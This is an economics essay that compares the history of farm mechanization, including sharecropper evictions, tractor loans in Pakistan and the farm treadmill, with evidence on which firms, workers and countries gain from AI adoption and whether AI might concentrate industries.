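Cotton farming in the South relied on sharecroppers, families who worked a landlord's plot with his mules and tools in return for about half the crop. Their number was already falling before the mechanical cotton picker, which is popularly blamed for displacing them, came into wide use. The census counted about 776,000 sharecroppers in the South in 1930 and about 541,000 in 1940, a fall of 30%. Manufacturers did not sell pickers in any number until after the Second World War, and machines still picked less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950.

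Tractors were available in the 1930s, but even southern landlords with thousands of acres were slow to buy them. The economic historian Warren Whatley explained why in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization* (1987). A tractor could plough a cotton field but could not pick the cotton, which took many workers for a few weeks in autumn. Landlords secured these workers by contracting families for the whole year. The families could also plough in spring at little extra cost, so a tractor saved almost nothing per acre. As a result, even a very large plantation could fall below the threshold size for buying one.

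Federal crop payments changed landlords' incentives. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 set up an agency, the AAA, that paid farmers to plant less cotton and so raise its price. Under the contracts for 1934 and 1935, the government paid 4.5 cents for each pound of cotton that an idle acre would normally have grown. Where a sharecropper worked the land, the landlord kept 4 cents and the sharecropper got half a cent.

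For an unplanted acre that normally grew 200 pounds of cotton, the landlord received $8 and the sharecropper $1. At 12 cents a pound, the sharecropper's half of that acre's crop would have been worth $12. A landlord who replaced the sharecropper with day labourers kept the whole $9, plus the whole crop on the acres he still planted, minus wages. Under the contracts, landlords were supposed to keep their usual number of tenants as far as possible, but they had a great deal of influence over the local committees that enforced this. Later rules gave tenants a larger share of the payments, which helped those who stayed but also increased what a landlord could gain by having none.

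In *Labor for the Picking* (1983), Whatley connects the government payments to the tractor. Landlords who had moved their sharecroppers off the land could hire many of them back by the day at picking time. Because landlords no longer needed to keep families all year, a tractor finally saved them money, and the government payments helped to pay for it.

Depew, Fishback and Rhode (2013), in *New Deal or No Deal in the Cotton South*, tested the first part of this argument with county data on AAA spending and the number of each type of farmer. They found that the programme contributed significantly to displacing black and white sharecroppers, as well as black tenants who managed their own plots. Counties that received more money also tended to grow more cotton, and cotton counties had other troubles in the 1930s, so it is difficult to separate the programme's effects from those of the Depression.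 Even so, the result makes it hard to blame machines for most of that decade's evictions.

*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) studies what happened when farm workers left for reasons unrelated to machines. The Mississippi River flooded a huge area in 1927, and many black families who had worked there moved away for good. Over the following years, landowners in the flooded counties modernised and put more capital into farming than landowners in similar counties that stayed dry. Landowners in the flooded counties had also tried hard to stop their workers from leaving, which is difficult to explain if they had wanted to mechanise all along. A flood also destroys mules, tools and buildings, so some owners may have modernised because they had to replace everything anyway, but it is clear enough that the workers left before the machines came.

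Federal payments and northern wages had weakened sharecropping before the mechanical cotton picker ended it. Landlords pushed sharecroppers out in the 1930s. Workers left on their own for better pay in the flooded counties after 1927, and across much of the South during the Second World War. Farms lost their year-round labour before the full set of machines arrived. One early picker could do the work of 50 to 100 people picking by hand, and by 1960 machines picked about half of the country's cotton. Evicted families then lost the day labour that had remained to them.

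### Tractor loans in Pakistan

In the late 1960s the World Bank lent Pakistan money for farmers to buy tractors. McInerney and Donaldson (1975), in *The Consequences of Farm Tractors in Pakistan*, surveyed about 200 farms that had bought tractors with these loans and compared each farm before and after. The average farm grew from 45 acres to 109. Some of the extra land was newly cultivated, bought or rented, but much of it came from landlords taking back their tenants' plots. About 4.5 tenants lost their land for each tractor. Labour per acre fell by about 40%, while yields hardly changed.

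A survey of the same farms could easily have reported that tractors created jobs, because the average farm used 60% of the old labour per acre on 2.4 times as many acres, or about 45% more labour in total. The loss appears only when the count includes the people who used to work the other 64 acres. Studies that compare farms with and without tractors miss this loss whenever the tractor farms have grown by taking over land that other people worked.

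At the same time, new wheat varieties and wells were making it more profitable for landlords in Pakistan to farm their own land, and fear of land reform gave them another reason to take it back from tenants. McInerney and Donaldson had no comparison group of landlords who faced the same conditions without a tractor loan, so some of the 4.5 tenants might have lost their plots anyway.

Binswanger (1978), in *The Economics of Tractors in South Asia*, reviewed the farm surveys from India, Pakistan and Nepal and found no good evidence that tractors more than paid for themselves in extra food. Supporters had argued that they would, because farmers could prepare the soil faster and grow more crops a year. Farms with tractors often had higher yields, but they also used more fertiliser and irrigation. When he compared farms that were alike in those respects, the advantage mostly disappeared. Any gains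 in yield or in the number of crops were too small for even very large surveys to detect.

If Binswanger is right, tractors in South Asia mostly replaced bullocks and people. That can still be worth doing when wages are high, but Pakistan in the 1960s had plenty of people looking for work. Bose and Clark concluded in 1969 that tractors in West Pakistan cost society more than they brought in, even before counting the labourers who lost their jobs. Johl, writing about the Indian Punjab in 1970, expected tractors to raise both wages and the demand for workers. An important difference between the two regions was that jobs outside farming seemed to be absorbing spare labour in the Indian Punjab.

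### Credit and tenure

Cheap loans change who can buy a machine by lowering its fixed cost. Suppose a tractor costs $4,000, loses $400 in value each year, and leaves its owner with an average debt of $2,000. The fixed cost is $700 a year at 15% interest and $540 at 7%. If the tractor saves $5 an acre, the subsidised loan reduces the smallest farm on which it breaks even from 140 acres to 108. Lenders usually want land as security, so a tenant on 12 acres gets none of this benefit, though his landlord may. The AAA's payments worked in a similar way in the South, since they gave landlords cash when few people there had any.

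A landlord who owned a tractor could have kept his tenants and ploughed their plots for a fee, as owners of power tillers do in Bangladesh, but he often earned more by evicting them and farming the land himself. A landlord who takes half the crop as rent earns more by evicting whenever farming an acre himself costs less than half the value of its crop.

A landlord might receive half of a crop worth $60 an acre as rent, or $30. If farming the acre with hired workers and bullocks cost him $35, he would keep only $25 by doing it himself, so the tenant would stay. A tractor that cut the cost to $28 would leave him $32, so he would gain $2 an acre by evicting the tenant. A subsidised loan that cut the cost by another $3 would raise that gain to $5. Better seed would have much the same effect, because a landlord without a tenant keeps all of the increase in the crop instead of half. These figures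 leave out the cost of breaking an agreement with the tenant, which was usually small in both the South and Pakistan. With secure tenure, the landlord would have had to pay the tenant to leave, and a gain of $2 or $5 an acre might not have covered the payment.

Land tenure seems to explain these two cases better than machine size. Landlords in the American South evicted sharecroppers before the mechanical cotton picker was on sale. Chinese farmers who kept their half-hectare plots harvested them with machines far too big for any one of them to own.

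California fits this pattern less well. Its small growers had the right to stay on their land, but they could no longer find a canner willing to buy from them. The size of the harvester did more to displace them, and there is little evidence that cheap loans to large growers had much effect. Public money did help large growers by paying for research and water.

In Pakistan, only large owners could get the machine, but small firms mostly don't face that barrier with AI, because paying by the token requires neither a loan nor land to pledge. The landlord's calculation carries over more easily. A company that hires a small agency to write its adverts will compare the agency's fee with the cost of doing the work itself using AI, just as the landlord compared collecting rent with farming the land himself. The agency may lose the contract even if it has the same AI as its client.

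## Who has gained from using AI so far

Larger farms bought tractors first, and buying one often led a farmer to take on more land. Similarly, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, and firms that spend heavily on it have been hiring faster than the rest. There is much less evidence that they are growing at other firms' expense.

### Adoption by firm size

In early May 2026, 19.8% of American businesses in a large, recurring Census Bureau survey had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Since December, it had risen only among firms with at least 20 employees, so large firms were widening their lead on this measure. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* follows the same survey to August,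 when the pattern was much the same.

The pattern is similar in other rich countries. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* that large firms across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are more than twice as likely to use AI as the average firm. In Ireland, 57.7% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 28.6% of medium firms and 17.2% of small ones, according to the national statistics office (CSO).

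Yes-or-no questions like these make AI use look more common at large firms, because one user is enough for a yes. Suppose one worker in twenty uses AI at every firm, whatever its size. A firm with four employees then has a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of employing at least one user, while a firm with 250 almost certainly employs one. The real gap is smaller, probably because a manager answering for 250 people mentions only the uses that matter to the business. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) warns that adoption rates alone can't show whether the gains go mostly to the largest firms or help small ones compete.

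Allen also finds that AI use varies less with size among small and mid-sized firms than it appears from the headline figures. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and firms with fewer than 50, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 employees answered yes about equally often. The differences by size grew once the question covered any business function. In a separate survey of executives, similar shares of firms used language models in every size class except the largest.

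Most firms that have adopted AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* draws on a Census supplement that covered 15 business functions, such as finance and marketing. It found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer. Adoption reached 50 to 60% only among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

Some press figures are far higher. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that 88% of small British businesses use AI regularly, based on a survey by Intuit, which sells the accounting program QuickBooks. That is five times the official Irish figure for small firms a year earlier, and faster adoption can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Firms that answer a software company's survey probably use more software than most.

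### Countries and households

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI, based on usage data. In the first half of 2025, the share was 22.9% in the Global North and 13.1% in the Global South (*AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2*, 2026). By early 2026, the shares were 27.5% and 15.4% (*AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1*, 2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the relative difference barely changed, with the North's share going from 1.75 to 1.79 times the South's.

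Wealth explains only part of the difference in AI use between countries. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 70.1%, while the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, came 21st with 31.3%. Among European Union firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI in 2025 ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

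Price is a heavier burden for poorer users. A $20 monthly subscription takes 0.5% of a monthly income of $4,000 but 10% of an income of $200. Language can add to the cost. In Asia Times, the fund manager Nilesh Jasani writes that text in non-Latin scripts takes two to six times as many tokens as the equivalent English, though he gives no source. Model-makers can reduce the language barrier. Microsoft attributes some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in Asian languages. Within the region, use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan.

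Nearly half of US adults use chatbots, but Axios reports that they mostly use them to look things up. People who want to do more soon reach a usage limit. O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, describes paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and still losing access for hours or days after using up the allowance. The next plan costs $100 a month and allows five times as much use. Both plans therefore charge the same price per unit of use, and households differ in how much they can buy.

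O'Malley worries that if AI proves as useful as the optimists expect and computing power stays scarce and expensive, poorer people will have to do without AI agents that manage money or argue with the government over benefits. The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen, which makes the second condition doubtful for everyday tasks. It is more plausible for tasks that only the newest models can do.

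### What heavy users spend

The best-known figures on AI spending come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for more than 70,000 American businesses. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) ranked these businesses in June by monthly AI spending per employee. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) updated the ranking in November.

| Firms by AI spending per employee | June edition | November edition | Change |
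|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $10,200 | +37% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | +31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | +43% |

The dollar gap in AI spending between the top 1% of firms and the median firm grew by more than a third in five months. But the median firm's spending grew slightly faster, so the ratio of top to median spending fell from about 655 to 625. If heavy users were pulling away as steadily as the forecast of concentration requires, the ratio should have risen. The top 1% also cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, according to Fortune (2026).

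The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* put the June gap at 680 times, dividing a rounded $7,500 by a rounded $11. It also said the figures covered US companies, but they cover Ramp's customers. In October, 56.8% of those customers paid for AI, about three times the share of all American firms that reported using it in the spring, so the median firm in a national sample would probably spend nothing on AI.

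The top 1% are also not the largest companies. Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed tech, finance and technical services firms. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts rented computing hardware as AI spending, along with subscriptions and tokens. A ten-person startup that sells an AI product may therefore rank near the top because of its customers' AI use rather than its staff's. In farming terms, a high rank is closer to having a lot of machinery per worker than to having a lot of land.

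Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Fortune applies the 80% only to revenue from businesses, which is a more cautious claim because millions of individuals also subscribe. Either way, both companies depend on a small number of customers, many of whom depend on investors.

Jasani makes the strongest case that this spending will lead to permanent concentration. He argues that large companies can fail a hundred times before they find a use of AI agents that works, while a startup can't afford to fail twice. He calls the result "token inequality" and expects it to reverse the advantage that technology has given small, quick firms for two decades.

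Some of his numbers are less impressive when compared with other data. He says business spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and early 2026, whereas Ramp (2026) found that total business spending on AI quadrupled in the year to February. Both could be true, because token spending started small, but the fourfold figure is closer to how much firms' AI bills rose. He also says a serious agent setup costs $4,000 per developer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that developers at a software company with no token limits spent an average of $856 on Claude Code, their main tool, in April 2026.

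His most striking figure is that one company's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in thirty days, or about 700 million each. At $1.15 per million, the average price Fortune gives for American businesses in March, that comes to about $810 per person. A well-funded startup could spend that much on each employee, but a corner shop could not.

Jasani also describes large companies running hundreds of agents without human help. But Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, so most use probably still depends on an employee to start and check the work.

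### Which workers became more productive

Early experiments raised hopes that AI would narrow the gap between workers. Noy and Zhang's 2023 writing experiment and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support both found that less experienced workers gained most. Other experiments from the same period found that people did worse with AI than without it on tasks beyond the model's abilities.

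Later studies of programmers are much less consistent. In some randomised trials listed by He and colleagues, developers finished tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, but in another, by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found that most of the gains went to experienced developers. This may be partly because the work changed. When a model supplies a first draft, it most helps people who couldn't have written one, but when it writes the whole program, the user has to notice what is wrong with it, and experienced programmers are better at that.

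He and colleagues followed one company for longer than these studies did, tracking 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for approval) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

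AI may not have caused all of that rise, because output in early 2026 also rose for developers who weren't using the logged tools. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to about 1.46-fold. The company-wide effect could be anywhere from 1.46-fold to 2.09-fold, because better models and automatic reviewers may also have helped people who didn't use the tools themselves. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

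Output rose 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for those a grade higher, but these differences were not statistically significant. Gains varied far more with how heavily developers used AI than with their seniority. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26%, and light users gained nothing. However, early adopters were already much more productive than their colleagues, and productive developers may find more to do with AI.

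The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is reassuring but isn't strong evidence about quality, because people were checking less and developers don't revert faults that nobody notices. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from 19% to 84%.

Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for every pull request. Each extra pull request cost about $37 if AI caused the entire increase in output, or about $61 if it caused only the 1.46-fold gain. These figures leave out engineers' time, including time spent on reviews, but they are small next to an engineer's pay. The tool's price did not determine who gained at this company.

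### Whether firms that use AI grow

*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) matched Ramp's spending records with employment records for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by about 10% over the next two years, and all of that growth came from heavy users. Entry-level headcount at those firms grew 12%. Light users saw no significant change.

Heavy use did not cost much. Kharazian counted a firm as a heavy user if it was in the top third for AI spending per employee in its first three months, which took about $30 per employee a month. That is $3,600 a year for a firm of ten, although spending rose afterwards. Small firms were less likely to adopt AI but used it more intensely when they did. Kharazian suggests that AI lets them do work they would otherwise have had to hire specialists for, such as building software or analysing their finances.

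AI may not have caused the growth. Adopters were already larger and growing faster, and more of them had venture capital. A firm that has just raised money often buys new software and hires people in the same year. Kharazian found that hiring picked up only 6 to 12 months after adoption, which could mean that firms were gradually learning to use AI or gradually spending their investors' money. Surveys of early tractor owners had the same weakness.

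Nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, with higher rates among younger and more productive firms. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7%.

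These results are compatible if the gains from AI come mainly from heavy use, because a survey of ordinary firms should then find few of them. The executives who used AI averaged only about an hour and a half a week, and light use produced no measurable gains in the studies by Kharazian and by He and colleagues. It may also be too early to see the effect, as it was with tractors in the 1920s.

Even if AI did cause the 10% growth, that isn't yet concentration. Take a hypothetical industry of ten firms with 100 employees each, in which three use AI heavily and grow by 10% over two years while the others don't grow. The three firms' share of jobs rises from 30% to 32%, and the HHI, measured by jobs, rises from 1,000 to 1,002. If the three kept growing at that rate for twenty years and the others still didn't grow, the three would have 53% of the jobs and the HHI would be about 1,240. The effect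 on concentration therefore depends heavily on how long the faster growth lasts, and the study covers only two years.

Consolidation would also mean that firms without AI were losing sales or closing, and that fewer new firms were starting. Neither Kharazian nor Yotzov and colleagues measured market share, and headcount is a poor substitute because a firm can take its rivals' customers while cutting its own staff. The evidence on new firms points away from concentration. Allen cites research by Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas, who found that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. This shows that entry was easy, but many new businesses fail, so it doesn't show that the newcomers took much business from larger firms.

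OpenAI is more confident, and its *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) says that "frontier users and organizations are pulling ahead". The studies of heavy users support this on output and hiring, though OpenAI has an interest in customers believing that they will fall behind if they buy less.

### Money, skill and complementary assets

Firms and people can fall behind because they can't pay for AI, don't know how to use it well, or lack other assets that make it useful, such as orderly data and specialist staff. Farm history offers a remedy mainly for the lack of money. According to Axios, nearly 90% of American city homes had electricity by 1930, compared with about 10% of farms, because utilities saw little profit in running lines to scattered customers. Federal loans under the New Deal eventually closed that gap.

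Cheaper AI would help households like O'Malley's, startups without investors and people in poor countries. It would do less for the typical American firm, which could afford $30 per employee if it expected a return. Axios expects the AI gap to be harder to close than the electricity gap, partly because most people wouldn't know what to do with a frontier model even if it were free.

The company that He and colleagues studied is good evidence that skill matters separately from money. Everyone there had the same tools and no spending limit, yet gains ranged from nothing to threefold. Differences in people's jobs and motivation explain some of that range, but gains also grew as developers gained experience with the tools, which suggests they were learning. The remedy for a lack of skill is training and, above all, time to practise. He and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues, who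 found that a company can undermine its own productivity target by raising expectations without giving staff time to learn. In the United States, the Labor Department published a national framework for teaching AI skills in February 2026, and several AI companies helped raise $500 million in June for retraining workers. Axios doubts that basic lessons will help much, since experienced users have spent hundreds of hours on trial and error.

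A firm with twenty years of old software or paper records may get little from AI, even if its staff are trained to use it well. Within the same company, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

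A shortage of specialists probably has a similar effect. In 2025, 26.7% of large firms used AI for computer security, compared with 9.6% of medium firms and 3.7% of small ones, according to OECD figures reported in *Large businesses are far more likely to use AI for cybersecurity* (Nordqvist, 2026). This sevenfold gap between large and small firms is about twice the gap in general AI use among Irish firms. Security tools are more useful to a firm that employs someone to act on the warnings. A small firm could instead buy the whole service from a security company, much as a small farmer hired a combine with its driver.

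A subsidy aimed at the wrong problem would achieve very little. A firm with 20 employees that spends the median $16.32 per employee pays about $326 a month for AI. Halving that bill would save about $160 a month, which might buy a couple of hours of a consultant's time to organize its records.

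## Falling prices and the scarce asset

AI would consolidate an industry only if the firms that use it heavily took over what other firms leave behind. In farming, falling crop prices drove people out and their neighbours took the land. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described this process as a treadmill in 1958.

### How the treadmill works

Suppose a thousand identical farms each grow 1,000 bushels of grain on 25 acres. Grain sells for $5 a bushel and each farm has costs of $4,000, which leaves $1,000 to pay the family for its work and its land. Then a new machine, with matching seed, lets a farm grow 1,100 bushels for $3,900. Every 1% of extra grain on the market lowers the price by 2%.

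A few early adopters barely affect the price, so each earns 1,100 × $5 − $3,900, or $1,600. Once half the farms have switched, there is 5% more grain and the price falls to $4.50. Once nearly all have switched, there is 10% more and the price falls to $4.

| Yearly income | Price $5.00 | Price $4.50 | Price $4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | $1,600 | $1,050 | $500 |
| Late adopter, who switches last | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
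| Non-adopter | $1,000 | $500 | $0 |

Early adopters did well until the others switched too. Late adopters paid for a machine and ended up with half their original income, but without it they would have had none. Each farmer who switched made a sensible decision, but together they made themselves poorer. Consumers benefited, getting 10% more grain for 12% less money.

This result depends on how buyers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and in the example it is 0.5. Demand for food is unresponsive in this way because people who already have enough bread don't eat twice as much when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity were 2, the price would fall only to $4.75. Adopters would earn $1,325, more than they started with, while non-adopters would earn $750. Falling prices hurt non-adopters in both cases, but hurt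 adopters only when demand is unresponsive.

### Why gains end up in land prices

The non-adopter earns nothing from the 25 acres and stops farming. Suppose that $900 of the $3,900 a neighbour spends each year is the fixed cost of owning the machine, and that the other $3,000, or $120 an acre, depends on the area farmed. At $4 a bushel, an acre's 44 bushels are worth $176. If the neighbour's family has time to work more land, each extra acre therefore adds $56 a year to its income, and the neighbour could pay up to $1,400 a year for the non-adopter's 25 acres.

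Other neighbours can make the same calculation and bid against each other for the field. Because factories can build more machines but the county's land is fixed, most of that $1,400 goes to the field's owner. If the old method had no fixed costs, an extra acre used to be worth $40 a year to a farmer. It is now worth 40% more, even though the crop sells for 20% less.

Gaffney (1992), in *Rising Inequality and Falling Property Tax Rates*, uses a standard formula in which the price of land is its yearly income divided by the difference between the interest rate and the rate at which buyers expect that income to grow. With 7% interest and 2% expected growth, an acre that earns $40 a year is worth $800 and one that earns $56 is worth $1,120. But a buyer who borrows the full $1,120 owes about $78 in interest in the first year, while the land earns $56. Gaffney, a land economist, points out that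 a loan for machinery usually pays itself off, while a loan for land loses money for several years. The buyer needs other income to cover the gap, which favours people who already own land.

### Evidence for and against the treadmill

The productivity gain was certainly large. Alston (2017), in *Reflections on Agricultural R&D, Productivity, and the Data Constraint*, reports that American farm output rose 2.7-fold between 1949 and 2007 while the total quantity of inputs, including land and labour, fell by 4%. The treadmill implies that farmers, as farmers, kept little of this gain.

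Economists have not been able to confirm that. In the standard calculation, which Alston, Pardey and colleagues set out in *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, producers keep roughly η/(η + ε) of the gain, where η is the elasticity of demand and ε is the elasticity of supply. If both are 0.5, producers keep half. But this assumes that costs per bushel fall by the same amount on every farm. If costs fall most for farmers who were barely breaking even, and hardly at all for low-cost farmers, the low-cost farmers get a lower price while their costs stay almost the same. With the same elasticities, producers as a group then lose 1.5 times the total gain, and consumers receive 2.5 times it.

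Whether producers gain or lose can therefore depend on whose costs fell, which is hard to observe. Alston and colleagues conclude that firm evidence on whether producers lose overall has been hard to find. Demand is much more elastic for a farmer who can export, and at a demand elasticity of 4, producers lose in none of the cases Alston and colleagues calculate. Exporters lose this protection if farmers abroad adopt the same methods. The Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agriculture, traces the treadmill to the American Midwest in the decades after the Second World War, and the idea may fit that setting better than a small exporting country.

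A narrower, safer claim is that farmers who don't adopt a new method are worse off if other farmers' adoption lowers the price. The effect on adopters is less clear. IATP, a group that campaigns on farm policy, argues that many farmers who "got big" are now filing for bankruptcy. Bankruptcies show that size didn't protect everyone, but in 2024 small farms were much more likely than the very largest to have thin margins. This fits the treadmill theory if the largest farms keep adopting new methods early.

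The evidence on land prices is also mixed. By Gaffney's figures, the average farm cost about 6 years of a factory worker's wages in 1954 and about 17 years in 1987. Much of the increase came from farms getting bigger, but the price per acre, measured in wages, also rose by roughly half. Machinery made up only about 10% of farm assets in the late 1980s, so land was a much larger obstacle than machines for anyone who wanted to start farming.

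However, a footnote in the same work weakens the case. Farm real estate was worth about 5.6 times yearly farm revenue in 1910, when few farmers had tractors. The ratio was 2.6 in 1945, 5.9 in 1982 and 4.4 in 1987. Land prices absorbed much of the gain in the decades after the war, but they did not keep rising relative to farm revenue over the whole century.

Gaffney himself blames taxes more than machines. The average property tax on farms fell from 1.32% of value in 1930 to 0.77% in 1945, which made land a better investment. The tax rate is part of the denominator in the price formula, so in the earlier example the cut would raise an acre's price from $886 to $971, or less than 10%. A tax cut of that size can't explain most of the later rise in prices, though it may have attracted more investors.

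His figures on inequality have a similar limit, because they measure the consolidation of farms rather than of ownership. The Gini ratio for acres operated per farm, which is 0 when all farms are the same size and approaches 1 when one farm has nearly everything, rose from 0.58 in 1900 to 0.76 in 1987. For ownership, Gaffney cites a study by Villarejo of irrigated land in two California counties, where owners became fewer and their holdings larger between 1940 and 1982.

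Farm subsidies are the clearest sign that landowners collect gains meant for farmers. Alston estimated that of each dollar the US government spent on farm subsidies in 2006, farmers received about 50 cents, landlords 25 and consumers 20, and 5 were wasted. Landlords probably got their share because tenants will pay more for a field that comes with a government payment. Tenants would also pay more for a field that a new machine has made more profitable.

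### More software, but not more use of it

For AI to repeat this history, buyers would have to stop wanting more of what AI helps to produce, or a scarce asset would have to pass from the firms that leave the market to the firms that stay. Software is the best place to look for either change, because AI has changed it the most.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the same year were using AI privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Adopting all three raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a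 developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions that people can install) by 30%.

The effect shrinks at almost every step between typing code and publishing a program.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
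| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work that AI does not speed up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before, the next stage produces (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times as much. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives 1.54 for the next stage, the number of files changed. The measured figure was 1.51. Applying the formula four more times gives 1.09 for releases, compared with a measured 1.10.

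The formula also implies a ceiling. If writing code became free and unlimited, the A⁻³ term would vanish, the next stage would produce at most 1.59 times as much, and releases would rise by less than 10%. Agents have already exceeded that ceiling because they also help with the later stages. The model is highly simplified, and the researchers fitted its two parameters to only five measurements. Still, it makes sense that the limit is now the time of people who can check and finish software. A leading firm can hire those people, but it can't own them the way a farmer owns land.

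There may be a further limit after release. Demirer and colleagues tracked new programs in four online stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents became common, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store had been shrinking and recovered modestly, while growth on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate.

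People did not use more new software as a result. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise in any store. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

This could mean that the extra programs weren't very good, or that people have only so much time to find and use them. The data can't show which explanation is right. The study also had barely a year of results from agents, and it used ratings and downloads as proxies for how much people valued an app.

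### Customers' attention

Solmaz objects that software, unlike wheat, is not limited by a fixed amount of land. The number of new iPhone apps roughly doubled without any developer having to give up space to another, which supports this. But more farmland would have helped farmers only if people had eaten the extra wheat, and so far people have not used the extra apps. Solmaz is right about supply, but the app stores suggest that demand can be the limit instead.

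The objection is stronger for software that a company writes for itself, which the study did not cover. A small manufacturer that uses AI to build its own stock-keeping program isn't competing for anyone's attention. Companies probably have a great deal of such work that they could not previously afford to do.

Where programs do compete for customers, attention can be a scarce asset much like land. Suppose an app earns $50 from each of 10,000 customers and costs $400,000 to develop, or $40 per customer. Its maker can spend up to $10 per customer on advertising. If AI cuts the development cost to $100,000, the maker can spend up to $40. So can its rivals, and if they all bid for the same people, most of the $30 saving goes to the search engine or social network that sells the advertisements. Demirer and colleagues did not measure advertising costs, so this remains a prediction.

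Attention is limited because a day has 24 hours, but it is only partly for sale. A farmer who buys a field keeps it, whereas a firm that buys advertising has to pay again for the next customer. Customers who keep using a product out of habit are closer to owned land, and a firm can acquire them by buying the rival they use.

### Data and licences

Proprietary data are easier to own than a person's local knowledge. A farmer who bought out a neighbour did not get the neighbour's knowledge of the soil. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI moves local knowledge into databases, a firm that buys out a competitor could get its know-how as well as the business. They give the example of Walmart, whose central analysis of sales data can now outperform a shopkeeper's knowledge of which customers always want peppermint ice cream.

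Data isn't scarce in the way land is, because two firms can record what the same customer buys but can't plough the same field. Old records also lose value as customers change. Data would be scarce like land mainly where one firm sees something nobody else can, such as the maintenance history of every engine it has sold. The argument is a theory about what AI makes possible, and it doesn't measure how many firms are in that position.

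Licences are scarce because governments limit them. Imagine a tax filing that costs a client $500, of which $400 pays for the adviser's time. If AI cuts that $400 to $50, competition should bring the fee down. But if the law lets only a few licensed people sign the form, the fee could stay close to $500, and the signers would keep the saving. Many licences belong to a person and can't be sold, though, so a large firm would have to hire the holders, who could then ask for more money.

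Some licences can be bought and sold like land. New York limited the number of taxi medallions, the permits needed to pick up passengers on the street, and they sold at very high prices. They lost most of their value after companies such as Uber began carrying passengers without them. A government can end this kind of scarcity by changing a rule, and a competitor can sometimes end it by finding a way around the rule.

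### Existing land and capital

Land itself meets every condition, because it is limited, people own it and anyone with enough money can buy it. If AI makes legal advice, design and software cheap, people will have more to spend on things AI can't make more of, such as a house near good jobs, and the price of those things may rise. Price increases for buildings and machines are less likely to last, because high prices encourage people to make more of them.

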